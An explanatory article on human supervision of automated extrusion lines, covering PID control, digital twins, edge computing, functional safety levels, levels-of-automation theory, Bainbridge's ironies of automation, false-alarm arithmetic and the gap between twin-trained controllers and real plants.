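# Human oversight of automated production lines: digital twins, edge computing and the division of control between people and learned systems

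## How a production line is controlled, and where twins and edge computers fit

A production line is a sequence of machines that turns material into a product, and in most factories computers run it from moment to moment. These computers read sensors, compare the readings with targets, and adjust motors, valves and heaters to meet them. People choose the targets, keep the machines supplied and repaired, and step in when something goes wrong. For decades engineers also wrote every rule that the computers followed.

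Newer tools are changing that arrangement. A digital twin is a software model of a machine or line, kept up to date with live data, and some twins can send commands back to the equipment. Edge computing means running analysis or control on a computer at or near the machine instead of in a distant data centre. Together they make it practical to use a learned controller, whose control rule is trained on data or in simulation rather than written by an engineer. Such a controller may adjust a process every second or two, faster than anyone can check. Human oversight then depends on which values the software can change, how quickly and within what limits, and on who can stop it.

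### One temperature reading, from sensor to heater

In an imaginary example, a plastic extruder makes a flat sealing strip for doors, 40 mm wide. Pellets fall from a hopper into a heated steel barrel, where a rotating screw pushes them along as they melt. The melt leaves through a shaped opening, the die. Rollers then pull the strip through a water bath and past a width gauge to a cutter. Barrel temperature affects how easily the plastic flows, and screw speed sets how much of it reaches the die. *Development of a Subpath Extrusion Tip and Die* describes a medical-tube extruder on which a faster screw gives a larger tube, because more polymer comes through and it spends less time in the die, so it can swell more on leaving. Roller speed also matters, but in this example it stays constant.

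The barrel has several heating zones, each with its own sensor and heater. (The industrial extruder in *Data-Driven Modeling and Simulation for Optimizing Color in Polycarbonate* had nine zones along the barrel and one at the die, with a control band of half a degree either way.) One zone has a target temperature, or setpoint, of 200 °C. A thermocouple in the barrel wall, a junction of two metals whose voltage varies with temperature, produces a few thousandths of a volt. A wire carries this signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer in a cabinet beside the machine. The PLC converts the voltage to a temperature reading of 196 °C, calculates how much heat to apply, and switches the heater's relay.

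A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs, and it repeats this fixed cycle for as long as it has power. Engineers value the regularity of the cycle more than its speed. In the tests in *AMORT-V1* (2026), a study of security software for PLCs, each cycle had a deadline of 10 milliseconds, and the slowest of 210,000 cycles took about a third of a millisecond.

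NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three ways of running a process. In open-loop control the settings stay where someone put them, in closed-loop control the result feeds back into the next action, and in manual mode a person does everything. The heating zone is a closed loop, and the usual rule for closing it is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). Let *e* be the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The controller's output *u* is then

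u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

so that the heater responds to the present error, to the error accumulated so far, and to the rate at which the error is changing. The three constants are the gains, and an engineer chooses them for each loop. Suppose that Kp is 5 per cent of full heater power per degree, Ki is 0.1 per cent per degree-second, and Kd is 10 per cent for each degree per second. At 196 °C the error is 4 degrees. The errors since start-up add up to 300 degree-seconds, and the error is shrinking by 0.2 degrees a second. The output is

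5 × 4 + 0.1 × 300 + 10 × (−0.2) = 20 + 30 − 2 = 48 per cent

and the PLC delivers it by closing the relay for 48 of the next 100 cycles, which at 10 milliseconds each make up one second.

When the barrel holds steady at 200 °C, the other two terms are zero, and the accumulated term alone keeps enough heat flowing to replace what the barrel loses to the room. Nothing in the rule comes from training. A technician can check its arithmetic by hand, which is a good part of why plants trust it.

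### From the operator's screen to the planning office

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort the PLC and the rest of the factory's equipment into numbered levels. The thermocouple, the heater and the screw motor are at Level 0, and the PLC is at Level 1. Level 2 is the operator's screen, which shows the 196 °C as a number and a trend line beside its setpoint, and lets the operator type in a new setpoint for the PLC to hold. Level 3 covers the whole site. It includes the historian, a database that stores the readings, and the manufacturing execution system, which tracks the order running on each line. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The planning software there takes in metres of good strip and kilograms of scrap, rather than individual barrel temperatures, and sends down the next orders. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a planning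 computer at Level 4 cannot reach a PLC directly.

Control loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for the next. Suppose the gauge on the extruder reads 40.4 mm. An outer loop lowers the screw-speed setpoint from 60 to 59 revolutions a minute, and an inner loop in the motor drive holds the screw at 59. On many lines, a person acts as the outer loop, checking the gauge and turning the speed down slightly.

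A learned controller fits well in that outer position. Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026), in *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric*, describe a system of this type that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs in several factories. Its controllers, some learned and some rule-based, compute new setpoints and pass them to the PLC, which otherwise works as before. The system can also supply "virtual sensors", which are model predictions that other programs receive as if they were physical measurements.

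Learned models are used at other levels too. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes these uses by Purdue level. Some recent PLCs run small pre-trained models that flag abnormal readings. At Level 2, models check for early signs of equipment trouble, and at Level 3 they forecast maintenance from the historian's records. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, belong mostly to the business networks at Levels 4 and 5. Few of these uses affect the process directly, so a plant can use AI without any learned system controlling anything.

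### Models, shadows and twins

"Digital twin" is at least as loose a term. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, reviewed the manufacturing literature, found no common understanding of the term, and proposed classifying systems by how far data flow automatically between an object and its software counterpart. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives everyday examples. A computer design drawing of a car is a digital model, because no data pass automatically in either direction. A modern car's dashboard is a digital shadow, because speed and mileage reach it automatically but nothing goes back. A digital twin in the strict sense has an automatic flow in both directions, so a change in the software changes the machine.

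The same extruder could have a digital model, a digital shadow or a digital twin. An engineer who types last week's temperatures into a flow simulation to choose a better die is using a digital model. If the simulation takes in live readings and estimates the melt temperature at a point where no sensor fits, it is a digital shadow. It becomes a digital twin once it also calculates a screw speed and sends that speed to the PLC.

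Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications on true twins and more on models and shadows. Their 2018 count covers papers, not factories, so it doesn't show how many plants have a true twin today. Whenever a company reports a digital twin, the count is still a reason to ask whether the software can write to the machine. If it cannot, a wrong prediction does harm only when a person acts on it, or fails to act because of it.

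The classification describes how data moves between a machine and its digital copy, but not how people supervise it. A program that proposes a screw speed and sends it only after an operator clicks "accept" does not fit clearly as either a shadow or a twin, because it can send settings back to the machine but needs a person's approval each time.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, trace the concept of the digital twin to a 2002 presentation by Michael Grieves at the University of Michigan, on using linked real and virtual spaces to manage a product throughout its life. They date the practice to NASA in the 1960s and cite the simulations that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. People on the ground set those simulators to match the spacecraft, so by the data-flow test the simulators were closer to digital models than to twins. Su and colleagues expect research to lead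 eventually to twins that manage equipment autonomously with the help of language models and software agents. The write-back path from twin to equipment is the part of this forecast that matters for oversight.

### Why the computer sits beside the machine

Most PLCs are poorly suited to running a large learned model, because the program has to finish within every cycle and the device keeps little history to compute from. Plants therefore add a second, more ordinary computer near the line. On a factory floor, "edge computing" usually means computing on this machine, though NIST defines the term more broadly to include computing anywhere along the path from the data source to the cloud.

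The reason people most often give for edge computing is delay. In *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge*, Boadu, Kyei and colleagues (2026) found that a small fault-detection model took 0.09 milliseconds to run locally, while sending the reading to a cloud service and waiting for the reply took 23.1 milliseconds. The difference is real, but the test conditions were unlike a factory's. The sensor data were synthetic, and the "edge" computer was a rented server in an Amazon data centre, so the 23.1 milliseconds include no factory internet connection. Boadu and colleagues cite 300 to 800 milliseconds for ordinary cloud round trips.

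Running the model is also only a small part of a control loop. In the system that Gu and colleagues describe, the loop from PLC to edge computer and back is designed to take one to two seconds, nearly all of it for sampling once a second and passing data between programs. These times are design targets, not measurements. The governing rule is that the loop must never act on data more than about two seconds old. Moving the controller to the cloud would add the time for the network trip. For the extruder, a PLC cycle typically takes about 10 milliseconds, running a small model takes well under a millisecond, and the edge loop around it takes a second or two. A cloud call can add most of a second.

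A half-second delay hardly matters to a steel barrel that takes minutes to warm up. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) points out that common industrial network protocols tolerate some lag but are sensitive to jitter, the variation in when messages arrive. In its experiments, software on a shared edge server took over the PLC's job and controlled a robot arm, but such software proved hard to configure and run. An edge computer is therefore better suited to working alongside the PLC, and it is a doubtful replacement for it.

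The better argument for keeping control local is that networks fail. In Gu and colleagues' design, the control loop keeps running on the local computer if the factory loses its outside connection, and the cloud copy of the data is updated later. Their evidence is their own operating experience. Boadu and colleagues also built their system to survive disconnection, but left testing this to later work.

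Data volume and confidentiality are also reasons to process data at the edge. Boadu and colleagues' local model forwarded only alerts and compressed summaries, which cut the traffic for every 200 readings from 63.6 to 7.2 kilobytes. Confidentiality matters because the strip maker's temperatures and speeds are its recipe. CISA warns that process readings can reveal what a plant is doing, and that a model trained on them may retain that information long after the readings themselves would no longer be of interest.

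### Control and safety are separate jobs

The control system is there to make good strip, and a safety system brings the machine to a safe state when something dangerous happens, whatever the control system is doing. If the heater relay on the extruder sticks closed, the barrel goes on heating even though the PLC calculates an output of zero, and the plastic begins to decompose and give off gas. A separate temperature switch cuts power to the heaters at 260 °C. This switch is an interlock, which stops or blocks a machine when a sensor detects a dangerous condition. According to NIST, plants often keep safety systems independent so that a control system failure cannot disable them, and traditionally the two were not connected. Some newer products link them or combine them in one device.

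Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly when needed. IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to its standard IEC 61508, gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but does not provide functional safety, because nothing has to operate.

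The guide's other example, a blade under a hinged cover, could be the cutter at the end of the extrusion line. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the interlock must cut the motor's power and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. A separate requirement sets how reliably the interlock must do this, based on how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover. The standard expresses this reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the interlock in the guide's example needs SIL 2.

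Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, gives the bands as probabilities. In plain numbers they are:

| SIL | Function that runs continuously, or that the plant needs at least once a year: one dangerous failure in | Function that the plant needs less than once a year: one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 demands |
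| 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

A hundred thousand hours is a little over eleven years, but a company running a hundred such functions day and night, all at the weak end of SIL 1, should expect a dangerous failure about every six weeks. A SIL applies to a single safety function, not to a whole machine, and as Lundteigen explains, it involves more than the failure rate. A higher level also requires stricter methods for designing, programming and testing the function, because many software faults do not show up in failure statistics.

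In the Liveline system, the learned controllers move setpoints, while the fast interlocks and the limits on those setpoints remain in the PLC. Designing such limits, and the simpler fallback controllers that take over from a learned one, is a separate subject.

### Who may change what

NIST recommends giving each user only the permissions that the job requires, and leaving the physical key on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except while someone is programming them. Job titles vary and small plants combine posts, but on the imaginary extruder a typical division would be:

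| Person | May change | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Line operator, at the machine | Starts, stops and material; screw speed and temperatures within a set band; the emergency stop | The band itself, the PID gains, the program |
| Control-room operator, watching several lines or a whole process | Setpoints across units; switching loops between automatic and manual | Control logic and safety functions |
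| Process engineer | Recipes, permitted bands and PID gains; whether a learned controller runs, and on which values | Safety functions |
| Maintenance technician | Sensors, heaters and wiring; calibration; taking a loop out of service | Recipes; any bypass of an interlock without a permit |
| Safety engineer | Safety functions, their trip points and their SIL, after a risk assessment | Day-to-day production settings |

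Many extruders have no control room. Control rooms are more common in process plants such as chemical works, where a few people supervise hundreds of control loops.

When a learned controller is allowed to write the screw-speed setpoint, both it and the line operator can change the same setting, so someone has to decide how they share control. Four arrangements cover most cases. Suppose again that the strip measures 40.4 mm and the software calculates that a screw speed of 59 revolutions a minute would correct it.

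Under advice, the screen only shows 59, and the operator may enter 59, enter 59.5, or ignore it. Under approval, the software prepares the change but makes it only after a person accepts, so the person can only say yes or no. Under override, the software makes the change itself, and a person can reverse it or switch the controller off. This relies on someone paying attention all the time. Under exception, the software acts alone and alerts someone when it meets a limit, for instance when the gauge stops responding or the calculated speed falls outside the permitted band. This relies on the software being able to detect when a person is needed.

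Some of these forms of oversight are too slow for a fast controller. A controller that acts once a second makes 28,800 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and nobody can approve them one at a time. Approval suits changes that come a few times a day, such as a new recipe or a maintenance stop. Override is also difficult on this line, because if the strip takes 30 seconds to travel from the die to the gauge, the controller can make 30 more changes before the operator sees the effect of the first. NIST's design considerations note that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements. CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes, from active systems, which influence control directly and where problems can grow before operators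 notice them.

One line can use several arrangements at once. The extruder's PID loops have always run under exception, since nobody approves each heating adjustment. A forecast that the screw bearing will wear out next month is given as advice, while a new recipe needs the process engineer's approval. The learned controller might run under override for its first few months before the plant lets it run overnight with nobody at the screen.

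## Theories of how people supervise automation

Advice, approval, override and exception are a shortened form of a much older list. In the 1970s people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced that pair with ten levels of automation. Their report, written at MIT, was about undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which an operator controls remotely by giving a computer short pieces of work and watching how it gets on. Engineers call this supervisory control, and it equally describes someone who types in a setpoint and leaves the PLC to hold it. In plain words the levels are:

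| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has already decided | None: the person decides everything |
| 2 | Lists the options | Advice |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Advice |
| 4 | Selects one action, which the person may or may not take | Advice |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approval |
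| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Override |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it afterwards | Override |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it only if the person asks | Between override and exception |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports it if the computer judges that the person should know | Exception |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | None: nobody supervises |

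The match is loose towards the bottom because at level 9 the computer decides what the person needs to know, whereas in supervision by exception an engineer has normally written down the limits that trigger a call.

A single number also describes many systems poorly. For example, a camera may inspect every metre of strip and light a lamp when it detects a scratch. It does all of the inspection but doesn't act on the result, so it has no obvious place on the list. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by separating four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On the extruder, the gauge measures the width, a calculation shows that the strip is too wide, someone or something chooses 59 revolutions a minute, and the motor drive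 makes the change.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing part of it. They therefore held that a designer should judge a proposed level of automation first by its effect on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

### The four functions applied to digital twins

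Agrawal, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin*, turned the four functions into four roles for a twin: observer, analyst, decision maker and action executor. Their framework, Levels of Digital Twin, grades each role separately on five levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the other four, the twin either supports a person or works autonomously, in either routine or non-routine situations. A situation is routine for a computer if someone can write down the rule, so that the software doesn't have to learn it from data. Finding clusters in a million data points is therefore routine, while recognising a cat is non-routine.

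Three tasks on the imaginary extruder would come out like this:

| Role | Correcting the strip's width | Forecasting wear in the screw bearing | Setting up a recipe for a new plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Gauge and PLC collect readings (routine autonomy) | Sensor records vibration (routine autonomy) | Engineer enters material data and the twin adds past runs (routine support) |
| Analyst | Learned model predicts the width (non-routine autonomy) | Learned model estimates remaining life and a technician checks it (non-routine support) | Twin simulates the flow from written equations (routine autonomy) |
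| Decision maker | Learned controller picks a screw speed (non-routine autonomy) | Planner picks a date for the repair (manual) | Twin ranks the recipes and the engineer picks one (routine support) |
| Executor | Motor drive changes the speed (routine autonomy) | Technician replaces the bearing (manual) | PLC loads the recipe (routine autonomy) |

Agrawal and colleagues recommend filling in such a table from the bottom, because the action determines which decisions are needed, and the decisions determine what someone has to analyse and observe. In their worked example from construction, a manager wanted a twin to judge, within a minute and with 99.99% reliability, whether soil would bear a crane. The team had no data on soil after heavy rain or snow, and the developers said that no model they could build would come near the target. In the end, the twin handled only routine data, which still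 cut the work from about eight weeks to two or three days.

The framework is useful for planning, but the evidence for it consists of comments from eleven experts on drafts over three years. Nobody measured how well operators worked under the different grades. The framework also groups distinct kinds of oversight together, with "support" covering both advice and approval, and "autonomy" covering both override and exception. Where a twin has routine autonomy, people serve as the backup and do the work when something changes or goes wrong, which is the role that worried Lisanne Bainbridge.

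### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. The argument of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, can be set out in five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and the operator gets whatever is left.
2. What is left includes taking over when the automation cannot cope. Something is probably wrong with the process by then, so the job needs more skill than ordinary running.
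3. Skill at controlling a process, and knowledge of how it behaves, come from doing the work and fade without it.
4. A good decision also depends on knowing what the process has been doing lately, and someone who has not been controlling it has to find that out first.
5. Nobody can stay attentive to a process that almost never goes wrong.

Automation takes over the easy part of the job, leaves the hard part to people, and removes the practice they need to do it well. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

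To support her premise about skill, Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process swing around the target. She infers that an expert who has spent years watching a screen will perform like a novice. This is plausible, but the studies, as she describes them, compared novices with experts and did not follow experts as they lost practice.

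Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automated system has no time to gain this recent knowledge.

Among theories of how people supervise automation, those about attention have the firmest support. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments, which go back to Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails.

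If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. With a learned controller, there may also be no written rule to compare the results with.

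Bainbridge was clear that the argument applies more to some processes than to others. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. If a process is easy and cheap to stop, the automation can shut it down without anyone taking over. Only an automatic response can handle a failure that develops within seconds, and she thought that nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The difficult cases are plants that are expensive to stop and where failures develop slowly enough that a person is expected to intervene.

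Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A factory that installed a learned controller last year still has such people, so good results from a test in the first year are weak evidence of how well people will supervise the controller in the tenth.

### Losing the picture and trusting the machine

Later researchers described the loss of recent knowledge as a loss of situation awareness and developed a way to measure it. Situation awareness means perceiving the current readings, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. An extruder operator may see that the strip measures 40.4 mm, know that the plastic is running hot, and expect 40.8 mm in ten minutes. Someone just called to the screen may know only the measurement.

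Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four consequences of taking a person out of direct control: loss of situation awareness, lapses of vigilance, overtrust in the computer, and decay of manual skill. All four do more damage when the automation fails than in normal operation. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes a resulting problem she calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable and capable a system becomes, the less its operators know about its state and the less likely they are to take over successfully.

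A controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects. Suppose that dirt slowly blocks the extruder's die and a learned controller raises the screw speed to compensate. The gauge still reads 40.0 mm, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the screw reaches its limit. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Kaber and Endsley describe an aviation case in which an autopilot steered to counteract a failing engine and the crew did not notice the problem developing. Bainbridge proposed that the automation monitor its own corrections, as well as the product, for unusual changes. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of degrading gradually.

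Complacency is one form of overtrust. It is a failure to monitor the automation, and it usually develops when the automation is highly reliable. Automation bias, another form, is a tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An operator makes an error of omission by letting scratched strip go by because the camera's lamp is dark, and an error of commission by accepting 59 revolutions a minute when the gauge is obviously dirty.

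Bainbridge cites an earlier finding that operators let the computer make most assignments when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. A theory of trust in automation therefore has to account for workload as well as the level of automation.

### What an alarm tells an attentive operator

Some of what looks like complacency is a correct reading of the odds. Suppose that the extruder has a fault in one hour of every 1,000. Monitoring software gives one verdict an hour. It raises an alarm in 95% of the hours with a fault and in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours the result is:

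| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of 1,094 alarms, 95 are real. As a formula, this is

P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. The detector is not a bad one. Healthy hours are so common that even a small error rate among them produces ten times as many alarms as the faults do.

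An operator who works 1,760 hours a year on this line hears roughly 19 alarms, fewer than two of them real. The more carefully the operator keeps track, the more firmly they learn that an alarm is probably false, and responding slowly becomes reasonable. Ignoring the alarm would still be a mistake if the fault is serious, because the alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 8.7%. If each check takes ten minutes, the operator spends about an hour and three-quarters on false alarms for each real fault found, which may be worthwhile.

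People also learn to stop checking the strip when there is no alarm, because they almost never find anything. The chance of a fault is then about 1 in 20,000, and this operator would encounter a missed fault roughly once in eleven years.

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly help, since the share of alarms that are real would only rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. An operator monitoring fifty such detectors, all independent of each other, would get four or five alarms in an eight-hour shift and a real one every two or three shifts. The false alarm rate has to be measured per hour, because software that gave a verdict every second, with a 1% false alarm rate per verdict, would raise 36 false alarms an hour. These calculations leave out the worst case, in which one fault sets off dozens of alarms together.

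### Better displays, rehearsal and doubts about levels

Designers' obvious reply to much of this is to show people more. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard, requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. On the extruder, the display would show the screw speed that the controller is about to set and how close that speed is to its limit, as well as the width. An operator could then see signs of the blocked die long before the strip went wrong.

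Bainbridge doubted how much displays could help. Operators will not keep watching even a well-designed screen for a failure that almost never happens, and a display that suits normal running may hide the start of an abnormal state. If people are to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed they can follow, even where a less transparent method would work better. This is a drawback for learned controllers, which are often attractive because they find settings no engineer would have written down. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold and that AI has added new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks.

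Turner, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the Loop*, reviewed research on automated manufacturing and recommended that people always oversee critical flows of information and remain active participants. They cite a NASA study of an autonomous satellite operations system that needed many human interventions even though the operators could not inspect its lower-level decisions. However, access to information does not make someone an active participant. Kaber and Endsley went further and proposed intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved in the live work, for example by choosing the strategy while the computer carries it out. The choice of which function to automate matters, since Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that automating the execution of tasks helped people most during normal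 operation but hurt their recovery after a failure.

Rehearsal addresses the premise about practice more directly. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is plainly impractical, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A digital twin looks well suited to this, because operators could practise on the previous night's conditions, but a twin fitted to normal production may be least accurate when the machine breaks down. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators trained in general strategies for solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

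Other critics object to the levels themselves, because a single scale suggests that more automation must mean less human control. An interlock that stops the cutter, for example, adds automation without removing any control the operator would want to keep. Sheridan, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), answered the complaint that the 1978 list gives designers no guidance by saying that it was never meant to. David Kaber, who had helped to build one of the later taxonomies, made a stronger criticism in the critique that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World covered in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions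 fail to match real operations. Endsley (2018) disagreed in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*.

The critics are right that a level of automation is a poor explanation of how well people supervise a line. Two lines that both run under override can differ in how fast the process moves, what the screen shows and how often operators practise, and any of these may matter more than the override arrangement. The levels still describe who does what. Bainbridge's argument depends instead on operators' practice, recent knowledge of the process and attention, which investigators can check in a particular plant.

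### Predictions for the four arrangements

Applied to the four arrangements, the theory gives these predictions:

| Arrangement | While the software works well | When it is wrong or stops | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | People stay aware and keep their manual skills, but checking the advice adds work | They follow some bad advice, and miss problems on which the software is silent | People catch bad advice as often as they would catch their own mistakes |
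| Approval | Checks get shorter as requests multiply and the record stays good | Wrong proposals go through, especially on busy shifts | Rejections track the quality of proposals even after months of good ones |
| Override | Output improves, while attention and skill decline | People step in late, or take over clumsily; steady output hides slow faults | Operators without recent practice take over as well as those who control by hand |
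| Exception | People are free for other work and know least about the process | The call comes late or not at all, most calls are false if faults are rare, and the person needs time to catch up | People called in cold diagnose the fault as quickly as people who were already at the controls |

These predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size, such as whether an operator under override will be two seconds or two minutes late. The theory is also easy to defend after the fact, because a good takeover can always be attributed to a good display or an experienced operator. The most informative comparisons would therefore hold the display and the process constant, record how long each operator has gone without manual control, and include a failure that the operators do not expect.

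## How twins and decisions made beside the machine can go wrong

An operator supervising a learned controller has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and correct it, and the line keeps running in the meantime. If every part made during that time is bad, then

bad parts = production rate × (time to notice + time to respond)

A line making 60 parts a minute, corrected after five minutes, has made 300 bad parts. Suppose that the imaginary extruder runs at 15 metres a minute and its cutter makes 25 cm pieces, which is also 60 a minute. After a wrong change of screw speed, the five minutes might go like this:

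| What happens | Minutes | Bad pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty strip travels from the die to the width gauge | 0.5 | 30 |
| Nobody is looking at the screen | 2 | 120 |
| The operator works out whether the strip or the gauge is wrong | 1.5 | 90 |
| The operator switches the controller off and enters the old speed | 0.5 | 30 |
| The flow of plastic settles | 0.5 | 30 |

Constant attention would save 120 of these pieces, but not the 60 lost to travel and settling. Defects that the gauge cannot measure go undetected for much longer. If brittleness only shows up in a laboratory test once a shift, as many as 28,800 pieces can go through before the test.

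The formula assumes a constant fault, but a controller that acts every second can keep making the fault worse. If it moves the screw speed by 0.1 revolutions a minute each second in the wrong direction, the speed is off by 6 revolutions a minute after one minute and by 30 after five, unless a limit stops it. The accumulated deviation grows with the square of the delay, so it is four times as large if the operator takes twice as long. Counting parts is irrelevant to injuries, because a single event is enough to cause one, so plants rely on interlocks to prevent them.

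### Learning from a twin that is wrong

Delay only matters once the controller has done something wrong, and training against a twin creates a particular way of going wrong. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe how Liveline trains controllers for polymer lines. The twin takes in 120 time steps of signals such as barrel temperatures and screw speed, and predicts the next 30 steps of outputs such as melt temperature and part dimensions. A reinforcement learning program then practises on the twin. For a single output, such as width, its score at each step is

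score = −α × (predicted width − target width)² − β, with β subtracted only if the predicted width is outside its limits

where engineers choose α and β for each product. No real strip enters this calculation. If the twin wrongly predicts a perfect 40.0 mm at some setting, the program earns full marks there.

Suppose the extruder's operators have always kept the screw between 55 and 65 revolutions a minute and one barrel zone between 195 and 205 °C. The twin has no data outside those ranges, so it extends the pattern smoothly and predicts a very steady width at 70 revolutions and 212 °C. The training program tries thousands of combinations and settles on this one. On the real line, the flow starts to surge and the width swings by half a millimetre. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that controllers can do very well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies,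 and can then be dangerous on real equipment.

Errors in the twin cause problems even when they average out to zero. Suppose that ten candidate controllers would each score 80 on the real line, and that the twin's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically 5 points. The best of the ten will then appear to score about 88. With a thousand candidates, the best will appear to score about 96 but will still score 80 on the line. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this simulation optimization bias and shows that it leads to systematic overestimates even when the errors are unbiased. Liveline trains several controllers in each cycle and keeps the best, so the same bias applies to the extent that the scores come from the twin. However, half the weight in the company's final score is on a penalty for departing from the setpoints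 that operators actually used. Liveline added the penalty to win operators' trust, but it should also keep controllers close to conditions on which the twin has data.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and plant

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated process and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's score in simulation and its score on the real machine. A plant can tolerate a fairly large reality gap if the controller is robust enough to keep the performance gap small.

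The easiest way to measure the gap between a twin and its line is a replay. Engineers feed recorded commands from the line into the twin and compare its output with what the line did. Suppose three successive widths on the line were 40.0, 40.3 and 40.7 mm, and the twin gives 40.0, 40.1 and 40.3. The squared differences are 0, 0.04 and 0.16. Their average, 0.067, corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of a millimetre. A replay covers only the conditions that the old controller produced, and a new controller may produce different ones. Errors also build up once the loop closes, because each wrong action changes the state from which the next one starts. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replays for diagnosis and notes that closed-loop control amplifies a gap of any kind.

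The other measurement is the correlation between controllers' scores in the twin and their scores on the line, which engineers find by running several controllers in both. If three controllers score 70, 80 and 90 in the twin but 65, 60 and 50 on the line, the correlation is about −0.98, and a plant that picks the controller with the highest twin score will install the one that performs worst on the line. This test shows whether the twin can be used to choose a controller, which is what a plant needs to know, but it requires running poor controllers on real material.

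Gu and colleagues report that Liveline's twins predict the direction of change correctly 78% of the time on average, with a wide spread. Many of the misses may involve tiny fluctuations that do not affect control, so the figure does not mean that 22% of the controller's moves are wrong.

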